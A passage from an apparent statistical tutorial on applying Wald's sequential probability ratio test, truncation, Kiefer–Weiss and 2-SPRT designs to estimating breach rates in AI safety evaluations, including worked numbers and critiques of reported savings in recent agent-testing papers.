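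The result depends on several assumptions. The procedure draws each query independently from a fixed collection, so every trial has the same probability of success. For a single item, that collection contains just one prompt. A fixed rule scores each answer as right or wrong, and Wang treats the score as given. Answers have a maximum length, which keeps the average cost of a trial finite. The lower limit covers procedures that choose each query based on earlier answers, but only if each query reveals a bounded amount of information. The two limits coincide only as the permitted error approaches zero. At ordinary error targets, the formula is a good guide to how costs change but gives only a rough estimate of their size.

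### Where the region should sit

Placing the indifference region symmetrically around the threshold is convenient but may not be safe. Suppose a company's policy allows no item a breach rate above 10%. With p0 at 5% and p1 at 15%, the test passes an item with an 11% breach rate about 27% of the time and one with a 12% breach rate about 18% of the time. Both items violate the policy, but passing them does not count as a missed breach, because the 5% limit on missed breaches applies only to breach rates of 15% or more.

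Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, found this weakness in an earlier proposal for testing whether driver-assistance systems brake without cause rarely enough. The proposal used Wald's test to compare the shortest acceptable average distance between failures with an even shorter one. This reduced the amount of driving, but the test only decided whether the system was barely acceptable or clearly worse. A system slightly below the acceptable standard could pass more often than the stated error allowed. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require both distances to be at least as long as the shortest acceptable distance. In a safety evaluation, this means p1 must be at or below the threshold, and p0 must be below p1.

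*Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on testing LLMs with imperfect judges, uses the same placement for a fixed number of trials. Its null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above the permitted level. Under that hypothesis, the chance of wrongly certifying the model is greatest when the failure rate is exactly at the permitted level, so the paper limits the chance calculated at that rate.

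Wang recommends the opposite, setting the acceptable value at the reliability an application needs and the unacceptable value somewhat below it. For breach rates with a 10% threshold, this could mean a p0 of 10% and a p1 of 15%. A model that just meets the requirement then almost always passes, but so do many that narrowly miss it, so Wang's placement gives the benefit of the doubt to the developer. For a safety threshold that a model must not exceed, the placement for driver-assistance systems seems right because it gives the benefit of the doubt to the people who would be harmed.

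The table compares four possible regions for a 10% threshold, with both error targets at 5%:

| p0 and p1 | Flags an item at 5% | Passes an item at 10% | Passes an item at 12% | Average trials at p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 5% | 39% | 18% | 52 |
| 10% and 15% | under 0.1% | 95% | 60% | 243 |
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 159 |
| 2% and 10% | 50% | 5% | 2% | 52 |

Moving p1 down to the threshold while leaving p0 at 5% triples the average number of trials at p0. The evaluator can restore the original average by lowering p0 to 2%, but the test will then flag half the items with a 5% breach rate, which is well within the policy. This may be acceptable if a well-trained model breaches on fewer than 2% of trials for most items. If typical items have breach rates of 4% or 5%, the effort saved on trials would go into investigating harmless items. It therefore makes sense to base p1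 on the policy and p0 on what a good model can achieve, then check whether the budget allows enough trials to distinguish them. Betschinske and colleagues criticise the earlier driving proposal for choosing its second value arbitrarily, when that value largely determines how much testing is needed.

Shim (2025), in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance*, has a more basic objection to testing just two values. Shim reports that Wald gave two reasons for doing so. A mistake about a value between the two has little practical effect, and mistakes become less likely as the true value moves further beyond the second one. But some experiments are meant to find out whether an effect is large enough to act on. An advertising campaign that raises clicks by 0.1% may not be worth its cost, while one that raises them by 5% would be. The tester then needs to recognise values between "no effect" and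 "worth acting on". Wald's test has no verdict for these values, so Shim argues that either verdict it can give is an error.

The objection applies only partly to safety evaluations. An evaluator who would be alarmed to learn that an item with a 12% breach rate had passed was not indifferent to that rate, and so chose the wrong region. Lowering p1 solves that problem. Few safety evaluators need to test whether the breach rate lies inside the region, as Shim proposes for practical significance, because they mainly want to know whether the rate is too high.

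### Rare breaches

For some behaviours, even a 5% breach rate would be far too high. Suppose the evaluator accepts a breach rate of 0.1% (p0) and considers 1% (p1) unacceptable. With both error targets at 5%, a breach adds 2.303 to the score and a clean trial subtracts 0.00905. An item without breaches needs 326 trials to pass. A single breach cancels about 254 clean trials, so an item with one breach needs 581 trials in all. An item fails if it has two breaches within its first 185 trials.

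A common alternative is the zero-failure plan. The evaluator fixes the number of trials and passes the item only if none of them is a breach. To keep missed breaches at 5% or less, the probability that an item at p1 has no breach in n trials must be at most 5%:

(1 − p1)^n ≤ beta

For a p1 of 1%, this gives 299 trials, which Kaur also calculates as the number needed to certify that a type of harm occurs in fewer than 1% of trials. The plan is simple and needs slightly fewer trials than Wald's test, which passes an item after 326 clean trials, but it fails too many good items. An item with a 0.1% breach rate has a 26% chance of at least one breach in 299 trials, which is enough to fail it. Wald's test could pass a clean item in 299 trials only if the evaluator accepted the same 26% chance of a false alarm.

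A fixed-sample plan can also meet both 5% error targets, but it takes 628 trials and must allow up to two breaches. Wald's test takes about 393 trials on average for an item with a 0.1% breach rate.

If an item fails the zero-failure plan and the evaluator runs another 299 trials, the chance of passing an item with a 1% failure rate rises from 5% to nearly 10%. Betschinske and colleagues describe the same problem in road tests, where a single event fails the system and extending the drive increases the risk of passing a bad one. Wald's test does little to shorten the quickest route to a pass. For them, its main advantage is that testing can continue after an event, because the score already takes that event into account.

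For still rarer breaches, the number of trials needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to p1. A zero-failure plan takes 2,995 trials for a p1 of 0.1% and about 300,000 for 0.001%. Kaur calculates a limit for evaluations that try to distinguish one harm rate from half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent trials with no harmful output change the odds by less than a factor of two. A sequential test can't help much at these rates because a safe item produces almost only clean trials, and each one changes the score very little.

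As a remedy, Kaur suggests making each trial more informative. Suppose a skilled attack succeeds on 90% of attempts against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. With these rates as p1 and p0, two clean trials in a row are enough for Wald's test to pass the item. But if the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, no number of trials can tell them apart. An evaluator who replaces a plain request with a skilled attack must choose p0 and p1 again, because a rate that would be alarming for an ordinary user's question may be unremarkable under heavy attack.

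Some evaluators will want to set p0 to zero because a safe model should never do what the item forbids. The ratio p1/p0 is then infinite, so the first breach ends the test with the verdict "above". Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, use this version to check whether a computer system ever violates a security property. Each clean trial adds ln(1 − p1), which is negative, to the score. Since an item that never breaches can't cause a false alarm, alpha is also zero and the lower boundary becomes ln(beta). For a p1 of 1% and a beta of 5%, the score reaches that boundary after 299 clean trials, which makes Wald's test the same as the zero-failure plan. Legay and Delahaye note that the sequential test always turns into a fixed plan when the threshold is 0 or 1, and that the fixed plan is the best possible test there. A program that leaves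 alpha at 5% by mistake will stop after 293 clean trials and miss 5.26% of items with a breach rate of 1%.

Setting p0 to zero makes sense when a single breach is disqualifying, however rare. One reproduced breach shows that the model can produce the forbidden output, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out. But a model that samples its words at random will seldom have a breach rate of exactly zero, and the error target of zero protects only items with that rate, so an item with a breach rate of 0.1% still fails 26% of the time.

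Also, the verdict "below" rules out only breach rates of p1 or more, so the true rate may still be above zero. Ahmadian and Torfah tested the design of a data bus, which carries signals between chips, for an information leak that a program had already found by searching every possible behaviour of the design. Their statistical program took 90,000 samples with a tolerance of 5% and reported no leak, because the runs that revealed it were rarer than the tolerance.

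## How many trials the test needs, and why fewer than a fixed sample

The number of trials Wald's test needs is random. One item with a 5% breach rate may pass on trial 27, while another with the same rate still has no verdict after 150. To budget for the trials, an evaluator needs to know the expected number, called the average sample number. Wald found a short way to calculate it.

### Wald's equation

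After a fixed number of trials, the expected score is that number times the expected change per trial. Wald's equation extends this to tests that choose their own length:

expected final score = expected number of trials × expected change per trial

The equation holds even though the test stops when its score is unusually high or low, because the test decides whether to run each trial before seeing that trial's result. Whether trial 40 takes place depends only on the first 39 results, and if trials are independent, the 40th result doesn't depend on them. So when trial 40 takes place, it changes the score by the same amount on average as any other trial. Adding up these contributions over all possible trials gives the equation. The expected number of trials must be finite, which follows from the earlier argument about blocks of 53 trials.

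If we ignore overshoot, the final score is either 2.944 or −2.944. An item at the acceptable rate of 5% ends at the upper boundary 5% of the time and at the lower boundary 95% of the time:

expected final score = 0.05 × 2.944 − 0.95 × 2.944 = −2.650

expected change per trial = 0.05 × 1.099 − 0.95 × 0.111 = −0.0507

Dividing the expected final score by the expected change per trial gives an average of about 52 trials. At the unacceptable rate of 15%, the expected final score is 2.650 and the expected change per trial is 0.0702, so the average is about 38 trials. An item that never breaches passes on trial 27.

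At a breach rate of 9.2%, the expected change per trial and the expected final score are both zero, so the equation gives 0/0. In this case, a second equation of Wald's applies, in which the expected square of the final score equals the expected number of trials times the variance of the change per trial. The expected square is 2.944², or 8.67, and the variance is 0.122, so the test takes about 71 trials on average.

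| True breach rate | Expected trials, ignoring overshoot |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 |
| 2% | 34 |
| 5% | 52 |
| 7% | 67 |
| 9.2% | 71 |
| 12% | 55 |
| 15% | 38 |
| 20% | 22 |

The curve actually peaks at about 8.7%, but it is so flat there that the difference is less than one trial. All these averages are below the roughly 90 trials that the fixed-sample plan needs (93 once we allow for whole numbers of breaches).

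The true averages are somewhat larger because of overshoot. By Wald's equation, tests that end further past a boundary must run longer on average. Summing over the possible stopping sequences gives averages of about 55 trials at 5%, 43 at 15% and a little over 80 at 9.2%. The increase is greater at 15% than at 5% because most tests at 15% end at the upper boundary, where the overshoot is larger.

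### How much evidence one trial gives

The two expected changes, 0.0702 and 0.0507, are examples of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two breach rates p and q it is

D(p‖q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D(p‖q) is the average evidence against the rate q from one trial when the true rate is p. It is zero when the two rates are equal and positive otherwise. The score rises by an average of D(p1‖p0) per trial when the true rate is p1, and falls by an average of D(p0‖p1) per trial when it is p0.

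The divergence changes when we swap the two rates. In the example, D(0.15‖0.05) is 0.0702 and D(0.05‖0.15) is 0.0507. Each trial of a 15% item is therefore about 1.4 times as informative as a trial of a 5% item, so the test needs proportionally fewer trials for the 15% item.

At any other true rate p, the expected change in the score is D(p‖p0) − D(p‖p1), so the score drifts towards whichever of p0 and p1 is closer to p by this measure. At p = 9.2%, the two are equally close and the score has no drift.

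### What the fixed plan wastes

If we tracked Wald's score during the fixed plan, its average after 93 trials would be 6.5 for an item at 15% and −4.7 for an item at 5%. Wald's test stops as soon as the score reaches 2.944 or −2.944. The fixed plan has to be long enough for later trials to outweigh unlucky early results, but most items don't need that many trials.

Stopping the fixed plan as soon as its verdict is certain saves some trials, but not as many as Wald's test. At a 15% breach rate, the ninth breach settles the verdict after about 60 trials on average, compared with 43 for Wald's test. At 5%, the 85th clean trial settles it after about 89, compared with 55. Wald's test needs fewer trials because it stops once a wrong verdict is sufficiently unlikely.

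Wald's test can need far fewer runs than the fixed plan over a whole set of prompts. The fixed plan takes 8,370 runs in total for 90 prompts. If 81 of those prompts never breach and the other nine each breach in 15% of runs, Wald's test needs about 2,600.

We can work out a general figure for the saving if we treat the score as approximately normal and set both error targets to alpha. Let d be the gap between the two rates, measured in standard deviations of a single trial, let z be the normal cutoff z(α), and let L be the height of the boundaries, ln((1 − alpha)/alpha). The fixed plan needs 4z²/d² trials. The divergence is d²/2, so Wald's equation gives 2(1 − 2·alpha)·L/d² trials at p0 or p1, and the ratio of the two is

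(1 − 2·alpha) · L / (2z²)

At 5% error rates this ratio is 0.49, so the test takes about half as many trials on average as the fixed plan. In our example the ratio is 0.58 at p0 and 0.42 at p1. It is lower at p1 because each trial gives more evidence on average when the true rate is 15%. As the target error rates approach zero, z² approaches 2L and the ratio falls towards one quarter.

### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

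In 1948 Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test, sequential or fixed, needs fewer trials on average at either p0 or p1 than a sequential probability ratio test, unless it has a higher false-alarm probability at p0 or a higher missed-breach probability at p1. The result requires independent trials with a constant breach rate.

One test minimises both averages, which is surprising because one might expect a trade-off between them. The proof starts with a different problem, in which the item is at p1 with some known probability and at p0 otherwise. Each trial adds a fixed penalty, and each kind of wrong verdict adds its own. The goal is to find the rule with the lowest expected total penalty.

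After any number of trials, the next decision depends only on the current probability that the item is at p1. If this probability is near 0 or 1, another trial would add more loss than it could save in penalties, so the best rule stops. In between, it continues. The probabilities at which it continues form a single interval, because the expected loss from stopping immediately with a given verdict is a straight line in the probability, while the expected loss from the best continuation is a concave curve. The best rule therefore has two cutoffs on the probability. The results affect the probability only through the likelihood ratio, so these correspond to two cutoffs on the likelihood ratio, which define Wald's test.

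Wald and Wolfowitz then showed that, for any Wald test and any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1, some choice of penalties for each trial and each wrong decision gives that test the lowest expected total penalty. This is the difficult part of the proof. A rival test with error rates no higher than Wald's has no larger an expected penalty for errors. Since its expected total penalty can't be lower, its expected number of trials can't be lower either, averaged over p0 and p1 with the starting probability as the weight. Moving the starting probability towards 0 puts nearly all the weight on p0, and moving it towards 1 puts nearly all of it on p1, so the rival can't have a lower expected number of trials at either rate.

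The theorem covers only p0 and p1, so it gives no guarantee for an item with a true rate of 9%. Other tests can need fewer trials on average there, including some that evaluators use to reduce the worst-case number of trials. The theorem also compares tests by their actual error probabilities, not their targets. In our example, the usual boundaries produce false alarms 3.4% of the time, so lowering the upper boundary until the rate reached the permitted 5% would save a few trials.

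### How close the test comes to the limit

Wang's lower limit on the trials any test needs depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, derives many limits of this kind from a single starting point. The divergence between everything a test observes under one rate and everything it observes under the other equals the expected number of trials times the divergence of a single trial. A verdict is only a summary of the results, so it can't separate the two rates better than the full results do. At p1 this means

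expected trials ≥ [ (1 − b) · ln((1 − b)/a) + b · ln(b/(1 − a)) ] / D(p1‖p0)

With both errors at 5%, the right side is 2.650/0.0702, or about 38. Wald's equation gave the same number, so without overshoot the test would meet the limit exactly. Wald's test loses almost no information when it reduces its results to a verdict, unlike most tests, because its final score is nearly the same every time it reaches a given verdict.

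Balsubramani measured the remaining difference on data from a published e-mail marketing experiment. Among customers who received an e-mail, 1.25% made a purchase, compared with 0.57% of the control group, and 18.28% visited the shop's website, compared with 10.62%. For each outcome, Wald's test had to tell the higher rate from the lower one, with error targets from 10% down to 0.01%. By an exact calculation over the number of successes, the test needed 2% to 14% more observations than the limit.

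Nearly all of this excess arose because the test made fewer errors than it was allowed. The false-alarm rate was 0.77 to 0.82 times its target, and the rate of missed effects was 0.96 to 1.02 times its target. When Balsubramani recalculated the limit using the error rates the test achieved, the excess fell to between 0.1% and 0.8%. Similarly, in our example, the true average of 43 trials at 15% is about 15% above the limit for 5% errors, but only about 1% above the limit for the test's real error rates.

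These calculations assume that observations are independent and that the true rate is either p0 or p1, both known. Under those conditions, another stopping rule could reduce the average number of trials only slightly, if at all.

### Savings reported for AI agents

Some published savings are larger than Wald's equation allows. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that tests whether a change to an AI agent has made it worse. Its worked example treats a 90% pass rate as acceptable and 80% as a regression, with targets of 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed regressions. The paper reports an average of about 52 trials if the agent still passes 90% of the time and about 34 if its pass rate has fallen to 80%, compared with 109 for a fixed sample.

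In our terms the breach rates are 10% and 20%, and the boundaries are 2.890 and −2.251. Wald's equation gives:

| | Pass rate 90% | Pass rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected final score | −1.994 | 2.376 |
| Expected change per trial | −0.0367 | 0.0444 |
| Expected trials | 54 | 54 |
| Reported by Bhardwaj | 52 | 34 |

The reported figure for the working agent is nearly right, but the 34 trials reported for the regressed agent is far too low. Bhardwaj's general formula for the working agent has a sign error. It divides a negative expected score by a positive divergence, so as printed it gives minus 54 trials. That error doesn't explain the 34, because the formula for the regressed agent is correct and gives 54.

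The fixed sample of 109 is also doubtful. The formula Bhardwaj cites for it gives 190, and it includes a factor of two meant for comparing two samples. A fixed plan for one agent, with the same rates and error targets, needs about 101 trials. The sequential test then saves a little under half the trials at both pass rates, instead of the reported 52% and 69%. Bhardwaj defines the stopping rule correctly, and none of these problems affect it.

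Bhardwaj also reports that the sequential test needed 78% fewer trials on average in experiments with four models on e-commerce, customer support and coding tasks. It stopped after 22 trials, while the fixed plan always ran 100. But the agents passed every trial, so the test always passed them in as few trials as it could. Similarly, our item with no breaches passes after 27 trials instead of 93, which is 71% fewer. An agent that sometimes fails would need more trials to pass. The experiments also couldn't show how often the test misses a regression, because no agent's pass rate had fallen.

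*AgentAssay* also proposes saving trials by starting the score from evidence about an earlier version of the agent instead of from zero. Suppose our evaluator starts an item at −1 because the previous model did well on it. If the new model's breach rate on that item is 5%, the expected number of trials drops from 52 to about 36, ignoring overshoot. But if the breach rate is 15%, the chance of missing it rises from 5% to about 14%. Bhardwaj gives a general bound, in which a starting score of size s can multiply the error rate by up to e^s, and calculates that a false-alarm target of 5% could become 37% in an extreme case. A safety evaluator should be reluctant to rely on the earlier evidence, since the reason for testing a new model is that its behaviour may have changed.

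The size of any reported saving also depends on the fixed plan used for comparison. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) write in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that Wald's test needs far fewer trials on average than a fixed plan. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds whatever the true rate is, gives a fixed plan of about 185 trials to estimate a rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Our test averages 55 trials for a 5% item, which is 70% fewer than Hoeffding's 185 and 41% fewer than the 93 trials of the exact binomial plan, which makes the same kind of decision as our test with the same error targets. Hoeffding's bound requires too many trials when breaches are rare because it also has to cover rates near 50%, where results vary most.

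Bhardwaj and colleagues make another claim about test length that doesn't hold up. They study a relative of Wald's test that certifies an agent as more than 80% reliable when a running product reaches 20. The betting fraction controls how strongly each result changes the product, and at 0.625 the product equals Wald's likelihood ratio for 90% reliability against 80%. They report that the average time to certification ranges from 14.6 tasks at a betting fraction of 1.2375 to 403.9 at 0.125, and conclude that a bad choice can make detection 28 times slower.

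But every agent in that simulation had a true success rate of exactly 80%, so every certificate was a false alarm. The times therefore measure how quickly false alarms arrived, not how long a good agent takes to be certified. At 1.2375, a success multiplies the product by 1.2475 and a failure multiplies it by 0.01, so an agent is certified if it succeeds on its first 14 tasks. An agent with 80% reliability does this 4.4% of the time, which matches the reported false-alarm rate. An agent with 90% reliability does it only 23% of the time, and its chance of being certified stays below 30% even with unlimited further attempts. The setting that looks fastest would therefore fail to certify most agents this reliable. With the Wald setting, an agent with 90% reliability needs about 82 tasks on average, according to Wald's equation and ignoring overshoot.

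### Borderline items and strict targets

The test saves about half the trials when an item's true rate is p0 or p1. Under the normal approximation, it takes longest when the rate is midway between them, where the score has no drift. Such an item needs L²/d² trials on average, which is L²/(4z²) times the number in the fixed plan.

| Both error targets | Ratio to fixed plan at p0 or p1 | Ratio at the midpoint |
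|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.36 | 1.25 |

Stricter error targets increase the proportion of trials that Wald's test saves when an item's true rate is p0 or p1, but reduce the saving when the rate is midway between them. With error targets below about 0.8%, the test needs more trials on average than the fixed plan for these borderline items, and the ratio of its average to the fixed sample size grows without limit as the targets get stricter.

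This happens because stricter targets move the boundaries outwards, and a score with no drift is slow to cover the extra distance. If a boundary is twice as far away, a score with drift takes about twice as long to reach it, while one without drift takes about four times as long. The number of trials in the fixed plan, like the number Wald's test needs at p0 and p1, grows roughly in proportion to L.

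Suppose the evaluator in our example lowers both error targets from 5% to 0.5%. An item with a true rate of 5% then needs about 103 trials on average, less than half the roughly 219 that a fixed plan needs. An item with a true rate of 9.2% needs about 229 on average, more than the fixed plan.

Whether this matters depends on how many items are borderline. If nearly all items have breach rates below 2%, the long tests are too few to add much to the total number of trials. If an evaluator chose prompts because an earlier model sometimes failed on them, many items may fall inside the indifference region, and the saving could disappear.

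### Very long tests

Test length varies widely, even for items at p0. At a breach rate of 5%, a quarter of tests stop on trial 27 with no breaches, and half have stopped by trial 49. But about 10% last longer than the 93 trials of the fixed plan, and about 2% last longer than 150. These long tests raise the average to 55 trials, above the median.

| True breach rate | Share of tests longer than 93 trials |
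|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 9.2% | 29% |
| 15% | 8% |

A test that has already run for a long time isn't due to finish soon, because its score is still between the boundaries and the earlier trials affect what happens next only through that score. After the first hundred trials or so, each further 11 trials end about 28% of the remaining tests when the true rate is 5% or 15%, but only about 16% when it is 9.2%. The chance that a test is still running therefore shrinks by a constant factor with every 11 trials but never reaches zero. At 9.2%, about one test in twenty goes past 200 trials.

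Over a large set of items, the long and short tests average out, so the total number of trials is fairly predictable. But the number for a single item is hard to predict, which makes planning difficult when each trial is an agent task lasting several hours and the evaluation has a deadline.

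## Capping the trials and checking results in batches

Evaluators with a deadline can cap the number of trials each item receives, whatever its running score. Statisticians call a capped test truncated. The cap is meant to end the few tests that would otherwise run to 200 or 300 trials. It hardly changes the average length. At a breach rate of 5%, a cap of 93 trials lowers the average from 55 to about 51. An item that reaches the cap still has a score between the boundaries, so evaluators have to decide beforehand what to do with it.

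### Items that reach the cap

Wald suggested going by the sign of the score, with a positive score giving the verdict "above". After 93 trials in our example, an unfinished item has between seven and ten breaches, and its score is positive if it has nine or ten. The evaluator could instead give every unfinished item the same verdict, or report it as undecided. Exact calculation gives these error rates:

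| Unfinished items after 93 trials | False alarms at 5% | Missed breaches at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the score | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| Always "above" | 13.0% | 4.3% |
| Always "below" | 3.2% | 12.2% |
| Reported as undecided | 3.2% | 4.3% |

In the last row, 9.8% of items at the 5% rate and 7.9% of items at the 15% rate end up undecided. In the other rows, those items get one of the two verdicts.

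Wald also gave an upper limit on the sign rule's error rates that can be calculated with only a binomial table. The cap can add a false alarm only if the item has nine or ten breaches after 93 trials. At a 5% breach rate, the probability of this is 3.6%, and adding the uncapped test's 3.4% false-alarm rate gives a limit of 7.0%. At a 15% breach rate, the probability of seven or eight breaches is 4.0%, and adding the uncapped test's 4.8% error rate gives a limit of 8.8%. The exact rates are 5.2% and 6.7%, which are lower because the limits also count tests that stopped before trial 93.

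It seems best to record items that reach the cap without a decision as "undecided". The evaluator can later resume the test from the stored score, with the same model and settings, and Wald's error limits still hold because they don't depend on a cap. Resuming only the items that failed under the sign rule would give them a second chance to pass, which the limits don't account for.

If a release decision needs a verdict on every item, treating undecided items as "above" is the safer choice. This affects few items if most are well below the acceptable rate. About one test in 700 reaches a cap of 93 trials at a breach rate of 2%, compared with 29% of tests at a breach rate of 9.2%.

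For the same reason, an evaluator should always report the share of undecided items. Suppose 80 of 90 items pass, four fail and six are undecided. Reporting that 4 of 84 items failed would leave out six items that are probably borderline. With unlimited testing, anywhere from four to ten of the 90 items would fail.

### Choosing the cap

A cap of 93 trials, the number the fixed-sample plan needs, is too low. Stepanov and Novikov (2026) point out in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* that a test that always stops by a certain trial can't have lower error rates than the best fixed plan of that length. The fixed plan barely meets both 5% error targets using all 93 trials, so a test capped at 93 has almost no room to stop early.

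| Cap | Undecided at 5% | Undecided at 9.2% | Undecided at 15% | False alarms, sign rule | Missed breaches, sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 58% | 30% | 10.4% | 11.5% |
| 93 | 10% | 29% | 8% | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| 150 | 2% | 13% | 2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

With a cap of 150 trials, about 1.6 times the fixed plan, even the sign rule gives error rates near or below the targets. A cap of 50 saves trials but leaves more than half of the borderline items without a verdict.

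### Calculating the errors exactly

The figures in these tables don't come from simulation. An evaluator can calculate them by keeping a list of the possible breach counts, with the probability that the item has that count and its test hasn't stopped. Each trial updates the list. A clean result leaves the count unchanged, and a breach moves it up by one. So the new probability of k breaches is

(old probability of k) × (1 − p) + (old probability of k − 1) × p

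If k is now at a stopping boundary, its probability comes off the list and goes into the total for that verdict. For an item with a 5% breach rate, the first seven trials go as follows:

| Trial | 0 breaches | 1 breach | 2 breaches | 3 breaches, still running | Stopped "above" so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.00% | 5.00% | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 90.25% | 9.50% | 0.25% | – | 0 |
| 3 | 85.74% | 13.54% | 0.71% | – | 0.01% |
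| 4 | 81.45% | 17.15% | 1.35% | – | 0.05% |
| 5 | 77.38% | 20.36% | 2.14% | – | 0.12% |
| 6 | 73.51% | 23.21% | 3.05% | – | 0.22% |
| 7 | 69.83% | 25.73% | 4.06% | 0.15% | 0.22% |

For example, 0.71% of items have two breaches after three trials. Each has a 0.05 probability of a third breach on trial 4, so the test stops "above" on that trial for about 0.04% of items (0.71% × 0.05). A third breach on trial 7 or later is not enough to stop the test, so those items stay on the list. No item stops "below" until trial 27, when the 25.0% with no breaches pass. By trial 93, 3.2% of items have stopped "above" and 87.0% "below", leaving 9.8% undecided.

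The list never has more than a handful of entries, so a spreadsheet can handle the whole calculation. Running it again with p at 15% gives the missed breaches. The expected number of trials is the sum of the probabilities that the test is still running just before each trial, up to the cap. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, calculate the same quantities backward, from the last permitted trial to the first, and publish their R code.

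The *One-Sample Binomial Routines* in the R package gsDesign include binomialSPRT, which sets up a capped version of Wald's test, and gsBinomialExact, which calculates the test's error rates and expected number of trials. A second R package, described in Kirk and Fay's *Exact Binary Sequential Designs and Analysis*, allows checks after every result or in groups, and gives exact confidence intervals once a test has stopped. According to Stepanov and Novikov, much of the open software for sequential tests requires the complete list of results at once. Their Python version takes one result at a time and can save its state, which suits an evaluation where the next trial depends on the score so far.

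### Tests designed for the worst case

A cap cuts off long tests without changing how the test behaves before it reaches the cap. In 1957, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked for a test whose boundaries make long tests less likely. The Kiefer–Weiss problem is to meet the same two error targets while minimising the largest average length over all possible breach rates. Wald's test minimises the average length only at p0 and p1.

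Novikov and colleagues solve it by picking one breach rate between p0 and p1. They count each trial as 1, assign a penalty to each kind of error, and work backwards from the last permitted trial. At every breach count, they compare the expected penalty for stopping with the expected total of further trials and penalties for continuing, and choose the smaller. This gives the best test for the chosen rate. They then adjust the rate until the resulting test needs the most trials, on average, at that rate. No other test with the same error rates can then have a smaller worst-case average, because it would have to average fewer trials at this rate, where this test is already the best. The search succeeded in every case they computed, but they doubt that anyone can prove it always will.

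Their first set of results uses the rates in our example, 5% and 15%. With both errors at 5%:

| Test | Average trials at the worst rate | Exceeded by 1% of tests at that rate | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiefer–Weiss | 65 | 134 | 182 |
| Wald, same errors | 72 | 269 | none |
| Fixed-sample plan | 93 | 93 | 93 |

The Kiefer–Weiss test takes longest here at a rate of 8.2%, the worst case. At that rate it averages only 10% fewer trials than Wald's test, but its longest tests are about half as long. The advantage grows with stricter error targets. With both errors at 0.05%, the Kiefer–Weiss test averages 282 trials, compared with 469 for Wald's test and 365 for the fixed plan. The authors play down these worst-case averages because at such a rate either verdict is about equally likely, so the test is no more useful than a coin toss.

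Gary Lorden proposed a simpler test that comes close to the optimum, the 2-SPRT. It compares an intermediate rate with p0 and with p1, keeping a score for each comparison. In our example, a suitable intermediate rate is 9.2%, where Wald's score has no drift. The scores are:

score against p0 = k · ln(0.092/0.05) + (n − k) · ln(0.908/0.95)

score against p1 = k · ln(0.092/0.15) + (n − k) · ln(0.908/0.85)

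A breach adds 0.609 to the score against p0 and subtracts 0.490 from the score against p1. A clean trial subtracts 0.045 from the first and adds 0.066 to the second. The test stops with the verdict "above" when the score against p0 reaches ln(1/alpha), and "below" when the score against p1 reaches ln(1/beta). With alpha and beta both at 0.05, both limits are 2.996, which keeps the probability of each error at or below 5%.

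These step sizes set the built-in maximum. A weighted average of the two scores, with 46% of the weight on the score against p0 and 54% on the score against p1, rises by 0.0150 on every trial, whether or not the trial is a breach. It therefore reaches 2.996 by trial 200. Since an average can't exceed both of its parts, at least one score must have reached its limit by then.

Stepanov and Novikov compared the two tests in a simulation with 20,000 runs for each setting. The data were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the tests had to tell a mean of 0 from a mean of 0.5. With guaranteed limits of 2.996, the 2-SPRT needed more observations than Wald's test in every setting, even at the midpoint (48 against 42), though it also made fewer errors. They then lowered its limits to 2.456 to match the actual errors of Wald's test. With these limits, the 2-SPRT averaged 37.1 observations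 at the midpoint and about 27.0 at the two endpoints, compared with 42.4 and about 24.3 for Wald's test. The longest run was 77 observations for the 2-SPRT and 384 for Wald's test.

The extra trials the 2-SPRT needs at the endpoints, about 11%, may matter more in a safety evaluation than the trials it saves at the midpoint. With guaranteed limits, an item that never breaches needs 46 trials under the 2-SPRT but only 27 under Wald's test. If most items rarely breach, Wald's test with a generous cap will probably use fewer trials overall. The 2-SPRT is more attractive for prompts chosen because an earlier model sometimes failed on them, or when a single long test would delay everything else.

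### Running trials in parallel

So far each trial has started only after the judge has scored the one before, which is slow. An evaluator can instead send ten copies of a prompt to the model at once and check the results when they return.

The simplest way to do this keeps Wald's test unchanged. The evaluator puts the ten results in the order in which it sent the requests, updates the score one result at a time, and ignores everything after the first boundary crossing. The error rates stay the same, and the evaluator wastes at most nine trials. Refusals are usually short and come back quickly, so ordering by arrival would tend to put clean results first and favour the verdict "below".

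Alternatively, the evaluator can check the score only at the end of each batch. Stepanov and Novikov stress that this is a different test, with its own error rates and lengths. Suppose an item breaches three times in the first six trials of a ten-trial batch and then not again. Wald's test would have stopped at the third breach, but by the end of the batch the score has fallen back to 2.517, so testing continues.

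Wald's limits on the error rates still apply, because the test stops only when the score is at or past a boundary. The overshoot is usually larger, so errors are rarer and tests are longer. In our example with batches of ten and no cap, an item at 5% needs about 62 trials on average instead of 55, and the false-alarm rate falls from 3.4% to about 2%. But the evaluator waits for about six batches instead of 55 separate trials. With many items to test, running one trial from each unfinished item at the same time reduces the waiting without adding trials, at least until only a few items are left.

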